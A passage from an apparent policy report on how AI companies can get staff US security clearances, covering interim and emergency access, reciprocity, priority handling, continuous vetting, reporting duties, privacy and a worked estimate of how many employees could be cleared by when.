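Part 117 allows DCSA to grant a contractor's employee interim eligibility while the full investigation continues. Security Executive Agent Directive 8 (SEAD 8), issued in 2020, sets the policy for all agencies, and the term in both documents is "temporary eligibility". DCSA routinely considers contractors' applicants for it, so the company does not have to ask separately. For an interim Secret, officials look mainly at the SF-86, the fingerprint results and proof of citizenship. An interim Top Secret requires more record checks.

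Jones points out that the government publishes no processing time for contractors' interim clearances. The nearest official figures are for preliminary determinations, which let people start a job before their vetting ends. These took an average of 11 days for moderate-risk posts and 24 days for high-risk ones between April and June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council. Officials make them on much the same evidence as an interim clearance, so a contractor's could plausibly arrive in two to five weeks. The averages fluctuate, though, and the one for moderate-risk posts fell from 26 days at the end of 2025 to 8 days one quarter later.

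There also appears to be no public figure for the share of applicants who get an interim. The share is probably lower at AI companies than at most contractors. Officials have little to go on at this stage except the applicant's own form, so if an honest answer raises a question, they will usually wait for the investigation. The Oakland engineer who ate cannabis gummies four months before applying would probably not get an interim, and neither would the researcher with parents in Chengdu. Their cases would carry on as before, and the lack of an interim would not count as a refusal.

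An interim Secret clearance gives access to ordinary Secret information, but not to Restricted Data, NATO information or communications security information. An interim Top Secret clearance gives access to more, though the Energy Department still decides who may see its weapon design data, and each intelligence agency decides whether to accept an interim clearance for SCI. Interim clearances are therefore much more useful to a biologist who has to read one Secret assessment than to a nuclear evaluator.

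DCSA can withdraw an interim clearance as soon as the investigation turns up a problem. The holder must then stop viewing classified information immediately and has no right to appeal. A company that relies on one person with an interim clearance could lose its only access to classified information during a crisis.

### The 80 percent figure

About 80 percent of workers going through vetting can start work before a final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council. That figure measures how many can start a job early, not how many can see classified information early. With a preliminary determination, an agency accepts some risk and puts a new hire to work on partial evidence. Many of these hires will never need a clearance. The number of preliminary determinations jumped between April and June 2026, largely because the Agriculture Department tripled its cases in the lowest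 tier, which does not lead to a clearance, and Homeland Security doubled its cases in the highest tier.

The figure is also rough, because the council has to collect the data from each agency separately and only about half had responded in the previous quarter.

A decision that lets people start a job does not help an engineer who already works at an AI company. To see classified information early, the engineer needs interim eligibility and must then meet the other conditions for access.

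### Urgent and one-time access

Executive Order 12968 lets an agency give someone temporary access above their existing eligibility level. The need must be urgent and unlikely to recur, the access can last no more than 180 days, and the agency must list the specific information in writing. If the information belongs to another agency, that agency must agree.

Suppose a biologist at an AI company has Secret eligibility and reports a worrying answer from a model. The agency's reply is Top Secret because one paragraph draws on intelligence about a foreign laboratory. An official could approve the biologist to read only that reply. A colleague with no clearance could not use this provision, because it requires a completed investigation. The company therefore has a good reason to get several people cleared at Secret early, even if it expects the worst findings to be Top Secret.

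The same order lets an agency, in exceptional circumstances, grant temporary eligibility to someone whose first investigation is still under way if official work cannot wait for it to finish. This route also depends on an agency wanting that particular person, and the agency must justify the decision, limit the eligibility to identified categories of information and speed up the investigation.

For people with no eligibility, the only quick route is the emergency provision in Executive Order 13526. An agency head or designee may disclose classified information to an ineligible person when necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. Officials must keep the amount of information and the number of recipients to a minimum. The information stays classified, so the recipient cannot pass it on. In principle, an agency could use this provision to brief an uncleared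 chief executive or a non-citizen researcher on the day of an attack.

A company can ask for an emergency disclosure but cannot demand one. The case for disclosure is strong if attackers are already using a released model to make a pathogen. It is much weaker if the company finds the problem in testing, because the company can remove the danger by delaying the release. The provision may not help with nuclear weapon design, since Restricted Data comes under the Atomic Energy Act, not the executive order.

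### Moving an existing clearance

Under Security Executive Agent Directive 7 (SEAD 7), from 2018, an agency should normally accept another agency's clearance decision, and do so within five working days. This process, which the government now often calls transfer of trust, covers moves to the same or a lower clearance level. The Performance Accountability Council reports that transfers within the Department of War took 2 days in the spring of 2026, slightly longer than before. The council does not yet have a comparable figure for the rest of the government.

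When a cleared person moves between agencies, the new agency may want a polygraph that the person has never taken. It can also review the person's eligibility again if someone has reported a new concern, or if the earlier agency granted eligibility only temporarily or on conditions. An interim clearance therefore may not transfer to a second agency. ClearanceJobs reported that contractors at the September 2026 advisory committee meeting complained about unresolved alerts from automated checks. A cleared employee with such an alert may keep working but be blocked from moving to a new contract or program. DCSA gives no firm time for resolving these alerts.

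Part of the trouble is that agencies cannot always see each other's records. DCSA is combining its unclassified vetting records in one database and expected it to handle transfers of trust by September 2026, with troubleshooting to continue for the rest of the year. The intelligence agencies are to get a separate system, the Transparency of Reciprocity Information System (TORIS). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) was still developing it in March, according to NISPPAC.

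Because of reciprocity, hiring someone who already has a clearance is by far the fastest ordinary way to get an employee who can read classified information. Suppose a company with the right facility clearance hires a cyber analyst with Top Secret eligibility from another defense contractor on January 11, 2027. DCSA could transfer the clearance by January 13. At the average processing time, an engineer who applied for the first time on January 11 would get a decision on September 11. The analyst would still need a contract task that requires the classified information, and a separate approval for SCI.

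However, the analyst may know a great deal about foreign hackers but very little about the company's models. LawAI found in its interviews that most up-to-date expertise on frontier AI is in private companies and universities. Few people with that expertise are cleared. A company would do well to pair a cleared hire with uncleared engineers and ask the agency for an unclassified version that they can all work from.

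Before recruiting, a company should find out which of its staff have held clearances. A former Air Force officer who left cleared work eighteen months ago can usually return to it without a new investigation, because the executive order allows this for up to two years if nothing has changed. The Defense Department's count of eligible people includes some who have left but are still listed as eligible.

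### Priority handling

An agency can ask DCSA to prioritize a case. DCSA has long offered agencies faster high-risk investigations at a higher price, but a contractor cannot buy this service because the Defense Department pays for contractors' investigations. The company therefore has to persuade its government customer to make the request. The customer can do so more easily if the company identifies the delayed task and the harm that delay could do.

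Giving priority to the investigation alone saves less time than it seems to, because the file then joins the queue for an adjudicator. Halving the average 97-day investigation would reduce the total wait for a Top Secret decision from 243 days to about 195. If the investigation took its usual time but an adjudicator finished the case in two weeks, the total would be 131 days. A company should therefore ask its customer to request priority for both phases.

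### Clearances without a classified contract

The Department of Homeland Security can sponsor people in the private sector for clearances under Executive Order 13549, even if their employer has no classified contract or facility clearance. The order covers people who help protect critical infrastructure, including subject matter experts whom officials select to assist. An AI company could argue that its cyber evaluators or security staff qualify, though the department might not agree. Access normally stops at Secret unless the sponsoring agency finds that the person has a demonstrated and foreseeable need for more.

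These applicants don't need a contract, but they must still be investigated. In the *State, Local, Tribal, and Private Sector Policy Advisory Committee (SLTPS-PAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) from the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the government's classification system, a Homeland Security official describes a law enforcement officer on a child exploitation task force whose clearance had been pending for eight months. The department called the clearance process a significant and complex issue and deferred it to a later phase of the committee's work.

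People who get clearances this way also need an approved place to read classified material. Homeland Security certifies rooms for Secret material at about 87 fusion centers, where state and federal officials share intelligence. An evaluator in San Francisco might have to go to one of these rooms, or to a federal office, to read each document.

Another program would help companies that want government work but lack a sponsor. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, plans to sponsor startups for facility clearances before they win a major contract. Vincent (2026) reports in *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* that a startup in a chosen field would share something like a product roadmap. DIU would then put the startup through the clearance process and hold the clearance for more than a year if DCSA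 approved it.

Blake Moore, DCSA's chief operating officer, said the agency's new process for such startups was five to six times faster because DCSA now handles the requirements for people and premises at the same time. He did not say how long the old process took. If Anthropic's 18-month wait had been shortened that much, the company would have had its facility clearance in three to four months. The program would do little for a frontier company that already has a facility clearance. It could matter more to a small firm that tests other companies' models for biological risks, although the firm's scientists would still need their own clearances.

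Companies with contracts may get some help from a policy on "overhead billets", posts that a company pays for itself because no single contract covers them. In March 2026, industry representatives complained to NISPPAC that a policy on clearing key managers had been in development for more than three years. ODNI replied that its overhead policy was awaiting the Director's signature. Depending on its terms, the policy might let a company clear an executive who decides on releases but does no contract work.

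### What DCSA's use of AI speeds up

Mark Nehmer, a DCSA official, said on June 16, 2026 that AI is cutting parts of background checks from months to hours. He explained that the agency wants AI to make "little tiny decisions" and pass the results to a person (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). One such decision might be whether the dates of a job on the form match the employer's records. A person still decides whether to trust the applicant.

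"Months to hours" is not a forecast for a whole case. In the quarter when Nehmer spoke, contractors' employees who got a first Top Secret decision had waited eight months on average. Even if AI had eliminated the investigation time, they would still have waited 146 days for initiation and adjudication. AI could also shorten adjudication by preparing files and picking out the simple ones. Moore said DCSA already uses it to prioritize and review facility clearance cases.

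ePreliminary, which would automate early decisions, is the tool most likely to help a company in a hurry. The Performance Accountability Council reports that progress in cutting waste is limited until DCSA can use it at scale. The tool is meant for preliminary determinations, but contractors' interim clearances rest on similar checks, so DCSA could probably adapt it for them.

Automation will help people with simple records most. Software can quickly confirm that an applicant has lived in Ohio since birth and has no debts. The file of a researcher with twelve foreign collaborators contains far more that a person has to read, and the researcher might even wait longer if the software keeps sending easier files ahead. The software could also confuse two people who share a common Chinese name and attach a stranger's record to an applicant's file, and a busy reviewer might not notice.

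### LawAI's proposals for AI specialists

LawAI proposed several changes in its November 2025 report on crisis staffing. Even the government's faster hiring routes take three to six months, but a crisis could require outside experts within days or weeks.

One proposal is a special clearance track that agencies could switch on in a crisis. It would fund more investigators, make greater use of interim clearances and reciprocity, and check clearance and suitability (a person's fitness for government employment) at the same time. Checking both at once would help only people who join the government. Adding investigators would now address the wrong phase, because investigations have sped up since the proposal was published and the queue has moved to the adjudicators. A crisis track designed today should pay for adjudicators first and train them before the crisis.

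LawAI also suggests that agencies agree on how to judge past drug use, with shorter look-back periods or more waivers for experts who pose little risk. The Bond Amendment would still bar current users, and no agency can exempt them. Adjudicators can already approve people who have stopped, so the change might not alter many decisions, but it could encourage applications from researchers who now assume that drug use four years ago disqualifies them.

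The largest proposal is a national reserve corps, a pool of experts whom the government would clear in advance and call up for short periods. Members would train together and have pay and job protection like those of military reservists. LawAI thinks this is the only one of its recommendations that might meet most of the need by itself. A reserve would also avoid the rule that stops contractors from clearing people in case they are needed later, because the government would sponsor members and their training would give them a reason for access.

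The corps would have problems of its own. In a crisis involving an AI company's model, the company will want its best evaluators at work just when the government calls them up. Members who own company shares would need waivers under conflict-of-interest law.

A company could act sooner on LawAI's less ambitious idea of "zero-hour" contracts, which keep experts on retainer to start work as soon as an agency calls. If such a contract included classified work from the start, such as regular exercises, the company would have grounds to sponsor its evaluators for clearances now.

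### What NSPM-11 ordered

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), President Trump's memorandum on AI and national security, addressed two of these subjects. Signed on June 5, 2026, it gave agencies 120 days, until October 3, to form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI from theft and copying.

The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, though a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026) makes this sound more definite by listing vetting among their tasks. The help is for securing the companies' own technology. For example, an agency might warn a company that an applicant has ties to a foreign intelligence service, but this would not bring the applicant any closer to a clearance.

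By the same date, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), refers to establishing the reserve, but OPM could have met the deadline by holding a planning meeting. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, which Mondaq republished, notes that the memorandum does not explain how the government will create the reserve. The memorandum also does not mention clearing members in advance, which is the part of LawAI's plan that would save the most time. OPM did not have to publish what it had done by October 3, so the deadline's passing is no evidence that a reserve exists, and a company should not count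 on one in its plans.

AI staff could also lose their access under another part of the memorandum, which directs security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable or change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. If a company lost its contract, its employees would also lose their reason for access. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for testing and for sharing intelligence about threats, so conversations about hazards could continue if an agency wanted them to.

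A later president can revoke a memorandum, and this one depends on Congress for money. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Horowitz, former NSA AI official Vinh Nguyen calls on lawmakers to write the memorandum's main elements into the coming defense and intelligence bills, with funding for talent and independent testing. Neither he nor Horowitz asks for faster clearances. Congress has already dealt with a related obstacle in the defense authorization act for 2025, which set up a pilot program that lets small contractors and universities do classified work on another company's approved systems. The program gives people with clearances a place to work but does not grant clearances.

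### Speed against risk

Most people who receive an interim clearance probably go on to receive a full one. Perry Russell-Hunter, the director of DOHA, told NISPPAC in March 2026 that 98 percent of all applications and reinvestigations end favorably, and interim holders have already passed a first check. But in 2017 Dan Payne, who then led the agency that became DCSA, said that he was withdrawing interim clearances every week and that some of the holders had turned out to be murderers and rapists.

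The Pentagon's letter from the same year is better evidence of where the weakness is. It covers contractor employees who received interim clearances and later lost their cases, most of whom had hidden a problem. Officials grant interims largely on the applicant's own account, so a candid applicant with an old debt may have to wait while one who leaves the debt off the form is cleared to start. The letter does not give the number of interims that turned out well, so we can't tell how common this is. But it suggests that granting more interims on the same evidence would mostly reward applicants who conceal problems. Adding quick independent checks, such as court and credit records, would be a safer way to grant more of them.

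The acceptable risk also depends on what the person will see. An interim holder can do little damage by knowing that a model's answer would not work, but could do a great deal by learning how to correct a flawed weapon design, and no later investigation can undo that disclosure. Agencies therefore have good reason to be generous with interim clearances for people who will see only conclusions and strict with them for people who will see technical details.

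Moving AI staff up the queue also delays other applicants, but a few cases would make little difference. *Overbaugh Written Statement* (Overbaugh, 2026), a defense official's testimony to a House committee, lists 142,800 Top Secret and 426,400 Secret investigations in DCSA's work. Twenty priority cases from an AI company would be about one in 7,000 of the Top Secret total. But shipbuilders and satellite companies have urgent work too, and priority wouldn't help anyone if every applicant had it. An agency could keep the system fair by tying priority to a particular hazard, whichever company employs the applicant, and ending it when the hazard has passed.

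Urgency alone may do little to shorten the wait, as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, shows. CISA lost about a third of its staff in the first year of the Trump administration. In June 2026 it began a push to hire 329 people and expected to make about 180 tentative offers by the end of the month, according to HSToday's *CISA Begins Hiring Push for 329 Employees*. On September 9 its acting director, Nick Andersen, warned of devastating weaknesses in the country's cyber defenses. He also said that about 250 recruits had been through screening and were waiting for their clearances, according to Smalley (2026) in *CISA head says agency must change quickly*.

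Anyone who had an offer by the end of June had waited at least 71 days by then. That is not slow for a clearance, and some recruits may have been waiting for other reasons, since Cybersecurity Dive describes them as holding tentative offers and waiting for a start date. But CISA's recruits do not seem to have moved much faster than anyone else, even though the agency had a public emergency, approval to hire and a parent department that sponsors clearances. An AI company that asks Homeland Security for urgent treatment would be competing with the department's own staff.

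## Continuous vetting after the clearance is granted

For decades, the government reinvestigated Top Secret holders about every five years and Secret holders about every ten. Between investigations, it relied mostly on clearance holders, their colleagues and their employers to report trouble. An engineer who ran up gambling debts a year after a Secret investigation might not have had a government credit check for another nine years.

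Trusted Workforce 2.0 replaced this cycle with automated checks that run for as long as a person holds eligibility. DCSA retired the periodic reinvestigation at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, according to the Performance Accountability Council. DCSA had scheduled 7,716 reinvestigations between January and March 2025, but only 73 between April and June 2026. The Energy Department, which clears nuclear evaluators, told NISPPAC that it reinvestigates someone only when it cannot resolve an alert or something the person reported.

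Under DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026), cleared employees of contractors must still submit a new questionnaire every five years, whatever their level of eligibility. For Secret holders, this is more often than before. DCSA counts from the date of the last questionnaire, so an engineer who signs the SF-86 on January 4, 2027 must submit another in January 2032. DCSA does not yet produce a report showing companies who is due, so security officers have to work it out from their own records.

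### The three stages

The government is introducing continuous vetting in stages numbered 1.25, 1.5 and 2.0. Stage 1.25 uses a limited set of automated checks. Stage 1.5 uses a wider set, which allows agencies to stop routine reinvestigations. In stage 2.0, the final stage, agencies combine the automated checks with their own information and with investigative work triggered by an event or by the passage of time.

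Clearance holders are at stage 1.5, and the Performance Accountability Council expects to move them to 2.0 in fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027. The move depends on new features in NBIS, the delayed computer system. Czyz testified that NBIS delays had already disrupted continuous vetting at a third of the agencies GAO surveyed for a 2025 report. The council rates its progress on managing risk as "Poor", the second-lowest of its five grades, because the improvements to continuous vetting are late. An AI company that clears people in 2027 should plan for stage 1.5.

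Intelligence agencies run a separate system, and DCSA cannot always see who is enrolled in it. If DCSA cannot confirm that an analyst arriving from an intelligence contract is enrolled, it will ask for a new questionnaire.

### What the checks cover

The checks at stage 1.5 cover criminal records, terrorism databases, credit reports, suspicious financial transactions, foreign travel, public records such as court filings, and the person's clearance status at other agencies. Some of these sources are updated much faster than others. A missed loan payment may take weeks to reach a credit report, while the FBI can report an arrest almost at once through its Rap Back (Record of Arrest and Prosecution Back) service.

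With Rap Back, the FBI keeps a cleared person's fingerprints and compares them with new ones that police and other agencies send in. If a new set matches, the FBI notifies the agency responsible for the person. It supplies the whole criminal record, however old the entries are, so the agency could also learn of an old arrest that the applicant left off the form.

DCSA began enrolling contractors' employees more widely in April 2026, starting with those whose fingerprints it had received since May 2018 (DCSA, 2026). It will next enroll people whose prints the FBI has held since June 2010. Everyone else will have to give fingerprints, possibly at their employer's expense, on a date DCSA has not set. Most AI company staff are recent applicants and belong to the first group. The defense contractor SAIC (2026) told its employees that enrollment was mandatory and that it hoped to finish by the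 end of 2027.

Some cleared people have noticed the change in their records and worried about it. ClearanceJobs' *Rap Back Notification in DISS and Your Clearance* (2026) quotes one who found a completed "rap back investigation" in the Defense Department's clearance database and got no help from DCSA. So many people are being added that such an entry may only record an enrollment. Companies must give all cleared employees the FBI's privacy notice, and they can prevent some alarm by explaining these entries at the same time.

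### One alert, from arrest to decision

Suppose a cyber evaluator has Top Secret eligibility, and police in Oakland arrest her for drunk driving on Saturday, March 6, 2027. They take her fingerprints and send them to the state, which passes them to the FBI. The FBI's system matches them with the set from her clearance application and sends DCSA a notice.

An analyst at DCSA first checks that the alert concerns the right person. This is easy with fingerprints but harder with a credit or court record, which a computer may have matched by name and date of birth. A wrong match could put a stranger's bankruptcy in the evaluator's file. The analyst then checks whether DCSA already knows about the arrest and whether it matters under SEAD 4. A drunk-driving arrest matters under the guidelines on alcohol and criminal conduct.

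If the evaluator told her company's security officer about the arrest on Monday morning, the officer will have filed a report, and the analyst can add the alert to a case that already contains her account. If she told nobody, DCSA will contact her or the security officer with questions and ask for the police report, the court outcome and the result of any alcohol assessment. She will also have to explain why she didn't report the arrest when she had a duty to, and her failure to report it may do her more harm than the arrest itself.

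DCSA can then close the matter, investigate further or suspend her eligibility. It would probably close a first offense once she had reported it promptly and completed whatever the court ordered. It would send an investigator if the records showed earlier arrests or if her account did not match the police report. It would suspend her eligibility if it thought it unsafe to let her keep seeing classified information while it learned more. She would then lose access immediately, and the case could lead to a statement of reasons and a hearing. Unless DCSA suspends her, she can normally keep working, although her company or its government customer may keep her out of classified meetings as a precaution.

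An alert about money follows the same path. When the researcher sold $4 million of his shares to investors, his bank may have reported the transfer as suspicious. An analyst who sees that report can't tell from the amount whether the money came from a share sale or a foreign government. The sale statement and the tax return should show the source. Without them, the alert could stay open for months while DCSA traces the payment.

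### How many alerts there are

DCSA told the advisory committee in September 2026 that about 984,000 of its stage 1.5 enrollments, roughly a quarter, were contractors' employees, according to ClearanceJobs. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) gives 948,000 for the same meeting, so one source probably transposed two digits. Either figure implies a total of close to four million people.

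The number of alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to more than 100,000 in the spring of 2025, according to Czyz. Part of the rise must come from enrolling more people. With nearly four million people enrolled, 100,000 alerts a quarter is about one for every 40 people. At that rate, a company with 20 cleared employees could expect around two a year. An AI company's number may be higher, because AI researchers travel more than most cleared people and have more complicated finances.

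Alerts are most useful when they contain something nobody had reported. The Performance Accountability Council counts such alerts separately and says that continuous vetting still produces them, but it does not state their share of all alerts. That share is the best available measure of what the system adds to self-reporting.

The number of alerts an agency reports depends heavily on what it counts as an alert. The Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 in one quarter, Jamison reports, several times the number Czyz gave for a quarter in 2025. The department probably counts every match a computer produces, including those an analyst dismisses at a glance. It rated 92 percent of the alerts low risk, 6 percent medium and 2 percent, or about 10,000, high.

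The number of cases that need an investigator after an alert tripled between April and June 2026, from 9,000 to 27,000, and the Performance Accountability Council does not explain why. Rap Back may have contributed, since DCSA began enrolling contractors' employees more widely on April 1 and would have received some old criminal records along with the new arrests. At the September meeting, participants asked whether DCSA could separate Rap Back issues from the rest, which would help to test this.

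All of these numbers may be unreliable. GAO checked seven agencies' data for the spring of 2024 and found that 86 percent of the continuous vetting data was inaccurate or incomplete, which was as bad as the data on processing times.

### What cleared people must report themselves

Automated checks miss a great deal that no database records, such as an engineer starting to date a foreign diplomat. The government relies on cleared people to report such things under Security Executive Agent Directive 3 (SEAD 3), which took effect in June 2017. Top Secret and Q holders have heavier reporting duties than Secret and L holders.

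| What happened | Secret or L | Top Secret or Q |
|---|---|---|
| Personal travel abroad | Report | Report |
| Contact with a foreign intelligence service | Report | Report |
| A continuing close relationship with a foreign national | Report | Report |
| Arrest | Report | Report |
| Bankruptcy, or a debt more than 120 days overdue | Report | Report |
| Applying for foreign citizenship or a foreign passport | Report | Report |
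| Treatment for alcohol or drug use | Report | Report |
| An unusual gain of $10,000 or more | No general duty | Report |
| A foreign bank account, property or business | No general duty | Report |
| Marriage, or a new live-in partner | No general duty | Report |
| A foreign roommate for more than 30 days | No general duty | Report |

Cleared people must also report certain warning signs in other cleared people, such as unexplained wealth or illegal drug use. Few employees will enjoy this duty, so a company should explain it before they apply.

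Reporting travel will take up the most time for AI researchers. The directive covers trips that are not on government business, so a researcher whose company sends her to a machine learning conference in Vienna should assume she has to report the trip. She submits her itinerary in advance, and the directive calls for approval before she leaves, although agencies have some freedom in how they apply this. If she adds two unplanned days in Prague, she has five working days after her return to report the change. The same deadline applies to an emergency trip, such as a visit to a parent in the hospital. An agency can refuse a trip it considers too dangerous for the traveler or for the secrets she knows.

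SEAD 3 requires cleared researchers to report a narrower range of foreign contacts than the SF-86 application form, which takes in many co-authors. They must report continuing relationships with foreign nationals that involve affection, personal obligation or intimacy, and contacts that involve exchanging personal information. A researcher would not usually have to report a monthly exchange with a foreign colleague about a shared dataset, but would have to report a friendship that grew out of it. After the first report, the researcher needs to update it only if the relationship changes significantly.

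The phrase "personal information" is vague enough to cover a dinner conversation about children at a conference. A cautious security officer will tell researchers to report doubtful cases, and DCSA will then receive many unimportant reports. Still, reporting is the safer choice, as it is on the SF-86.

Two reporting rules are easy to overlook. An evaluator with Top Secret eligibility who shares a house in Berkeley must report any housemate who is not a US citizen once they have lived together for more than 30 days, even if they work for the same company. Top Secret holders must also report gains of $10,000 or more. The directive gives inheritances and winnings as examples, and a large sale of company shares is similar enough that they should report it too.

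Until recently, contractors' employees made these reports through their security officer. DCSA's new online portal is meant to let them report directly. In a written question at the March 2026 NISPPAC meeting, Douglas Cameron objected that this bypasses the security officer, who often helps an employee give complete information and include mitigating facts. He also pointed out that companies must pass adverse information on to their government customers, which they cannot do if they never receive it. According to the minutes, DCSA had yet to answer. An AI company can deal with most of the problem by requiring cleared staff to tell the security officer whenever they use the portal.

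### Alerts that nobody resolves

LaToya Coleman of the contractor ManTech complained to the advisory committee on September 2 that open alerts were blocking employees' moves. ClearanceJobs reports that the problem extends to special access programs, and that contractors have no deadline for DCSA to resolve an alert and no reliable estimate of how long it will take.

The published waiting times cover applications, so they don't include this delay. For example, if the Oakland evaluator's drunk-driving case is still open in June 2027, she can probably continue with her current contract. But if her company then finds that a model gives useful help with attacks on power grids, and the agency that understands the problem runs a special access program, she may be unable to join the program and attend the meeting, even though she is cleared.

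Tom Giancoli of DCSA replied that the agency was collecting more information on how it manages and resolves alerts. He said it had trouble reaching some of the people concerned, and officials explained that some had changed employers or left cleared work. Contractors answered that others were still in their jobs and easy to find. They complained that DCSA sometimes writes directly to an employee and brings in the security officer only later, although the officer knows whether the employee still works there and has their current phone number. DCSA promised to consider involving the officer earlier.

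DCSA's explanation is reasonable for people who have left, but it does not explain the delays for people who are still employed. An April 2026 change to the clearance database should reduce the problem for those who have left, since DCSA says it gives people who lose their tie to a cleared employer a new "unenrolled" status. Contractors' request for a target time is modest, and Homeland Security already measures its own time, which averages 13 days. That average is a poor guide to difficult cases, because nearly all of the department's alerts are low risk.

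In the meantime, a company should ask its security officer to check for open issues before it offers anyone for a new program.

### Whether it speeds up first clearances

Continuous vetting was supposed to help applicants by freeing investigators from routine reinvestigations. It probably did so in the reform's early years, when the backlog was largest. Little further benefit remains, because DCSA had almost stopped scheduling reinvestigations before it formally ended them in June 2026, and the formal change freed hardly any staff.

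Some continuous vetting alerts need an investigator, and these cases compete with first-time applications. Some will then join the queue for an adjudicator, so an applicant in early 2027 could wait slightly longer. People who already hold clearances are more likely to benefit, because a new agency can accept someone whose records are under constant review without repeating the whole process.

Continuous vetting could shorten the wait for first clearances if agencies granted interim eligibility more readily because they expected to learn of later problems quickly. This argument has some force for arrests and debts but much less for foreign influence, because pressure on a relative abroad seldom leaves a record that automated checks can find.

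### Privacy

People who take a clearance accept monitoring for as long as they hold it. The government checks their debts, travel and court records without telling them each time, and the FBI keeps their fingerprints to compare with those of suspects. Collecting so much information in one place also exposes it to theft, as happened with the government's vetting files in 2015.

The government defends continuous vetting mainly on the grounds that employees consented to it. Applicants sign releases with the SF-86, and SAIC tells its staff that they gave permission for fingerprint checks when they applied. This consent is real but not very free, since an employee who withdraws it will lose the clearance and perhaps the job. For Rap Back, companies must give cleared employees the FBI's notice, but no signature is required.

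The old method was intrusive too. Reinvestigators questioned neighbors and former colleagues about people who had usually done nothing wrong, whereas a record check that finds nothing embarrasses no one. Record checks are also fairer in one respect, because they cover every holder at the same time. Under the old system, one person could go unexamined for nine years while another was reinvestigated in the same month they missed a payment.

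Errors are a more practical worry. The Interior Department's Interior Business Center notes that agencies must tell staff their rights over the use of their fingerprints and the accuracy of what Rap Back reports. Those rights help only if the employee learns of the mistake. An employee with a common name whose file contains a stranger's debt may not learn of it until a transfer stalls, so it makes sense to ask the security officer whether an alert is open.

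The use of social media in vetting may be the next dispute. ClearanceJobsBlog notes that Security Executive Agent Directive 5 already lets agencies collect social media information for vetting, and discusses its future use in continuous vetting. The directive limits agencies to public posts and forbids them to demand passwords. But software that scans posts for threats could easily misread those of AI researchers, who publicly discuss pathogens, cyberattacks and the end of the world as part of their work.

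People disagree more about whether employers should have access to alerts. Contractors have wanted the government to share what it learns so that they can act before a troubled employee does damage. Agencies wanted employees to have a chance to appeal if such information led to discipline or the loss of a clearance, Federal News Network reported around the start of 2020. Privacy law may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Joseph Kraus of ManTech argued that the limits come mainly from individual agencies' policies, which the agencies can change, Hakamaa reported. In March 2026 the Director of National Intelligence's office told the advisory committee that the wording of a policy on sharing information about insider threats was final and that the policy was close to being signed. Industry had been waiting for it for more than three years.

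An AI company has an unusually good reason to want continuous vetting alerts about its staff, because an employee in serious debt may be able to copy model weights worth billions of dollars. The company also has more ways to misuse the alerts. An unproven alert could influence a promotion or a layoff, and the employee might never find out. Sharing alerts with the company's security officer is defensible if managers outside the security team cannot see them and the employee can respond before the company acts.

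## How many staff could be cleared, and by when: a worked estimate

Suppose an AI company with a facility clearance nominates 200 employees for clearances, and its government contracts justify every one of them. Some are not citizens, some will not want to apply, and the rest will get their decisions at very different times. Four numbers multiplied together give a rough forecast:

*staff with eligibility by day t = staff nominated × share who are citizens × share who agree and are ready to apply × share with interim or final eligibility by day t*

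If 60 percent of the 200 are citizens, 120 can apply. If 75 percent of those agree and have their records in order, 90 will apply. If DCSA grants interim eligibility to 60 percent of those applicants, 54 can start early. A pool of 200 is large even for a frontier company, since LawAI counts only "hundreds" of researchers working directly on alignment, safety and security at companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

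### The assumptions

| Input | Base case | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 60% | The low end of the 60 to 75 percent estimated earlier from census data |
| Willing and ready | 75% | Assumed; no public source |
| Interims granted | 60% | Assumed, between two old figures |
| Complicated cases | 30% of applicants | Assumed |
| Complicated cases decided by day 250 | 30% for Secret, 20% for Top Secret | Assumed |
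| Average wait | 197 days for Secret, 243 for Top Secret | DCSA's latest figures for contractors |

The two old figures for the share of applicants granted interim clearances are far apart. An undated post in ClearanceJobs' *Obtaining Security Clearance* collection puts refusals at 20 to 30 percent, which implies that 70 to 80 percent of applicants get one. Another post in the collection, from 2018, reports that officials granted 80,000 interims while processing over 220,000 submissions, or 36 percent. The second figure is probably too low, because the submissions would have included people who already held clearances and were due for reinvestigation. Sixty percent is a guess between the two.

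A complicated case here is one with a problem such as close relatives in a high-risk country, an unresolved tax debt or recent drug use. In the base case, none of these applicants gets an interim clearance. This is a little pessimistic, but ClearanceJobs' *Interim Security Clearances Increasingly Critical for Industry* (2018) lists finances, drugs, alcohol and foreign contacts as common reasons for refusing one, and adds that many of those refused later got the final clearance. These cases are also slow. In the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Fiscal Year 2017 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations*, most intelligence agency cases that took over a year had several problems, and foreign influence was the most common single cause.

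Day 0 is the day the company's security officer opens the requests. Initiation then takes about 20 days. If interims take as long as preliminary determinations (11 days for moderate risk and 24 for high), the average interim Secret would arrive around day 32 and the average interim Top Secret around day 44. The base case therefore has half of the Secret interims and a fifth of the Top Secret ones in place by day 30, and all of them by day 90.

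DCSA used to be faster, and reported making interim decisions in 5 days (DCSA, 2020). In ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Process a Security Clearance* (2021), a DCSA official said that 92 percent of 62,000 requests that year had received an interim decision within 5 to 7 business days, though not necessarily a favorable one. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Security Clearance* (2024) still gave an average of a week. At that speed, most Secret interims would arrive before day 30, but a company should not plan on a week without a current figure for contractors.

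### Why an average of 243 days does not mean half are finished on day 243

An average gives the total waiting time divided by the number of people. It does not give the number who have finished by any particular day. Take ten applicants for Top Secret:

- Seven wait 180 days, two wait 270 and one waits 630. The average is 243 days, and seven have finished by day 243.
- One waits 180 days and nine wait 250. The average is again 243 days, but only one has finished by day 243.

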